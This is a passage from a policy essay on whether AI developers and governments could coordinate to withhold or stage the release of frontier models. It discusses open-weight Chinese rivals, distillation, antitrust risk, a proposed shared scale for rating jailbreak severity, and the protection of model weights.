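A nuclear buyer that lost its American fuel needed years to build an enrichment plant, but an AI customer that loses access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one almost immediately if it accepts somewhat weaker performance. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot charge less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and that customers can adapt their models and run them on their own computers. The German Marshall Fund says the most capable Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The French company Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models.

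These releases limit what the closed developers could achieve by holding back together. If they all agree to withhold a new model, everyone else waits only until the agreed period ends or an open-weight model matches it, whichever comes first. Suppose matching it takes six months. Withholding the model for one month gives software companies a month to repair flaws before attackers get a model that capable. Withholding it for a year gives them only six months, and for the other six the closed developers lose customers without keeping the ability from anyone.

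The calculation assumes that open-weight developers would progress just as fast if the closed models stayed unreleased. They might not, because some may learn from those models through distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer does not obtain the original weights and still needs chips and engineers, but it can reproduce some of the original's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models in this way. If open-weight developers depend heavily on distillation, withholding a model also delays them, and g grows.

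Companies that copy models can also make progress in other ways. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers also improve models with more efficient algorithms and designs, and that DeepSeek produced highly competitive models despite limits on its chips. Withholding models would therefore slow such companies but not stop them.

Some American officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Washington might keep American companies from using those models, but it could not remove them from computers in other countries. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that even at home, Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

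China's government could do more to restrain its own developers. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Many observers took the call for openness as support for more open releases, but Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

### Why the companies need governments

American AI developers would take a legal risk if they copied the London Club by themselves. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint delay of new models could count as such a limit even if its purpose was safety.

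Executives who separately express the same opinion in public have not necessarily made an agreement, so several of them can call for slower development without breaking antitrust law. Private talks about release dates would be much riskier. Both the government and customers can sue under the antitrust laws, and customers who win can recover three times their losses, so even a weak case may discourage companies from such talks. Regulators could publish guidance on which talks they consider lawful, but customers could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress could prevent those suits.

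The nuclear suppliers avoided this problem because governments made the agreement and applied it through their own export licences, so companies such as Westinghouse and Kraftwerk Union did not have to agree on anything among themselves. At a G7 summit in France in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked world leaders for a similar arrangement, a US-led coalition with binding safety rules and common terms for access to advanced models.

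The German Marshall Fund also wants a new coalition, because it considers the existing export-control groups too large and too slow for AI. The allies it wants to include have influence over the chip supply chain but few leading models to withhold. An agreement on models would depend far more on China, whose developers could supply any customer the coalition refused.

### Restraints that might work

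Developers already practise staged access, in which selected users get a model before the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the government. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review in which the government can see a model up to 30 days before release. A delay of that length does little harm to a developer, and it is probably shorter than the lead closed models have over open-weight rivals, so those rivals would not make it pointless.

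Companies could also adopt common conditions for release. Anthropic is drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, is. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the method takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it assists;
- how much skill and effort an attack would still require;
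- how easily other people could find the method.

On this scale, the Amazon method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The government and the company could at least have argued about it in the same terms. A common scale also carries less antitrust risk than a joint delay, because each company still decides what to release and when. Open-weight models must be tested before publication, because a developer cannot add a filter to copies that other people already have.

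Protecting weights from theft should be the easiest restraint to agree on. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model without the supplier's monitoring and can publish the weights. Each developer already wants to protect its property, so it gains nothing by having weaker security than its rivals. The nuclear suppliers' standards for guarding material applied to all states, including the suppliers, and AI developers could likewise accept a common minimum. But governments would have to avoid defining the danger by nationality. Rozenshtein warns that an export control on weights could lock out foreign researchers at American companies, including some who are needed to fix the safety problems.

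### Who would decide?

Critics of restraint doubt that it can preserve an American lead. An article in Lawfare argues that denying models to rivals does not keep the United States ahead, and Stratfor warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese developers win foreign customers. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI while open-weight models spread. These arguments are strong against long-term denial but weaker against a delay of a few weeks to repair software, because such a delay does not depend on a permanent lead.

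Staged access also gives a few companies and one government the power to choose who gets the strongest models first. The chosen users can fix their software early or gain a commercial advantage. A government could also use its control over foreign sales to discipline developers at home. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in October that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

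Public rules would make such abuses easier to detect. The London Club published its guidelines in 1978 partly to answer the charge that it was a secret cartel. The Trump administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing advanced models in early August 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with other governments.
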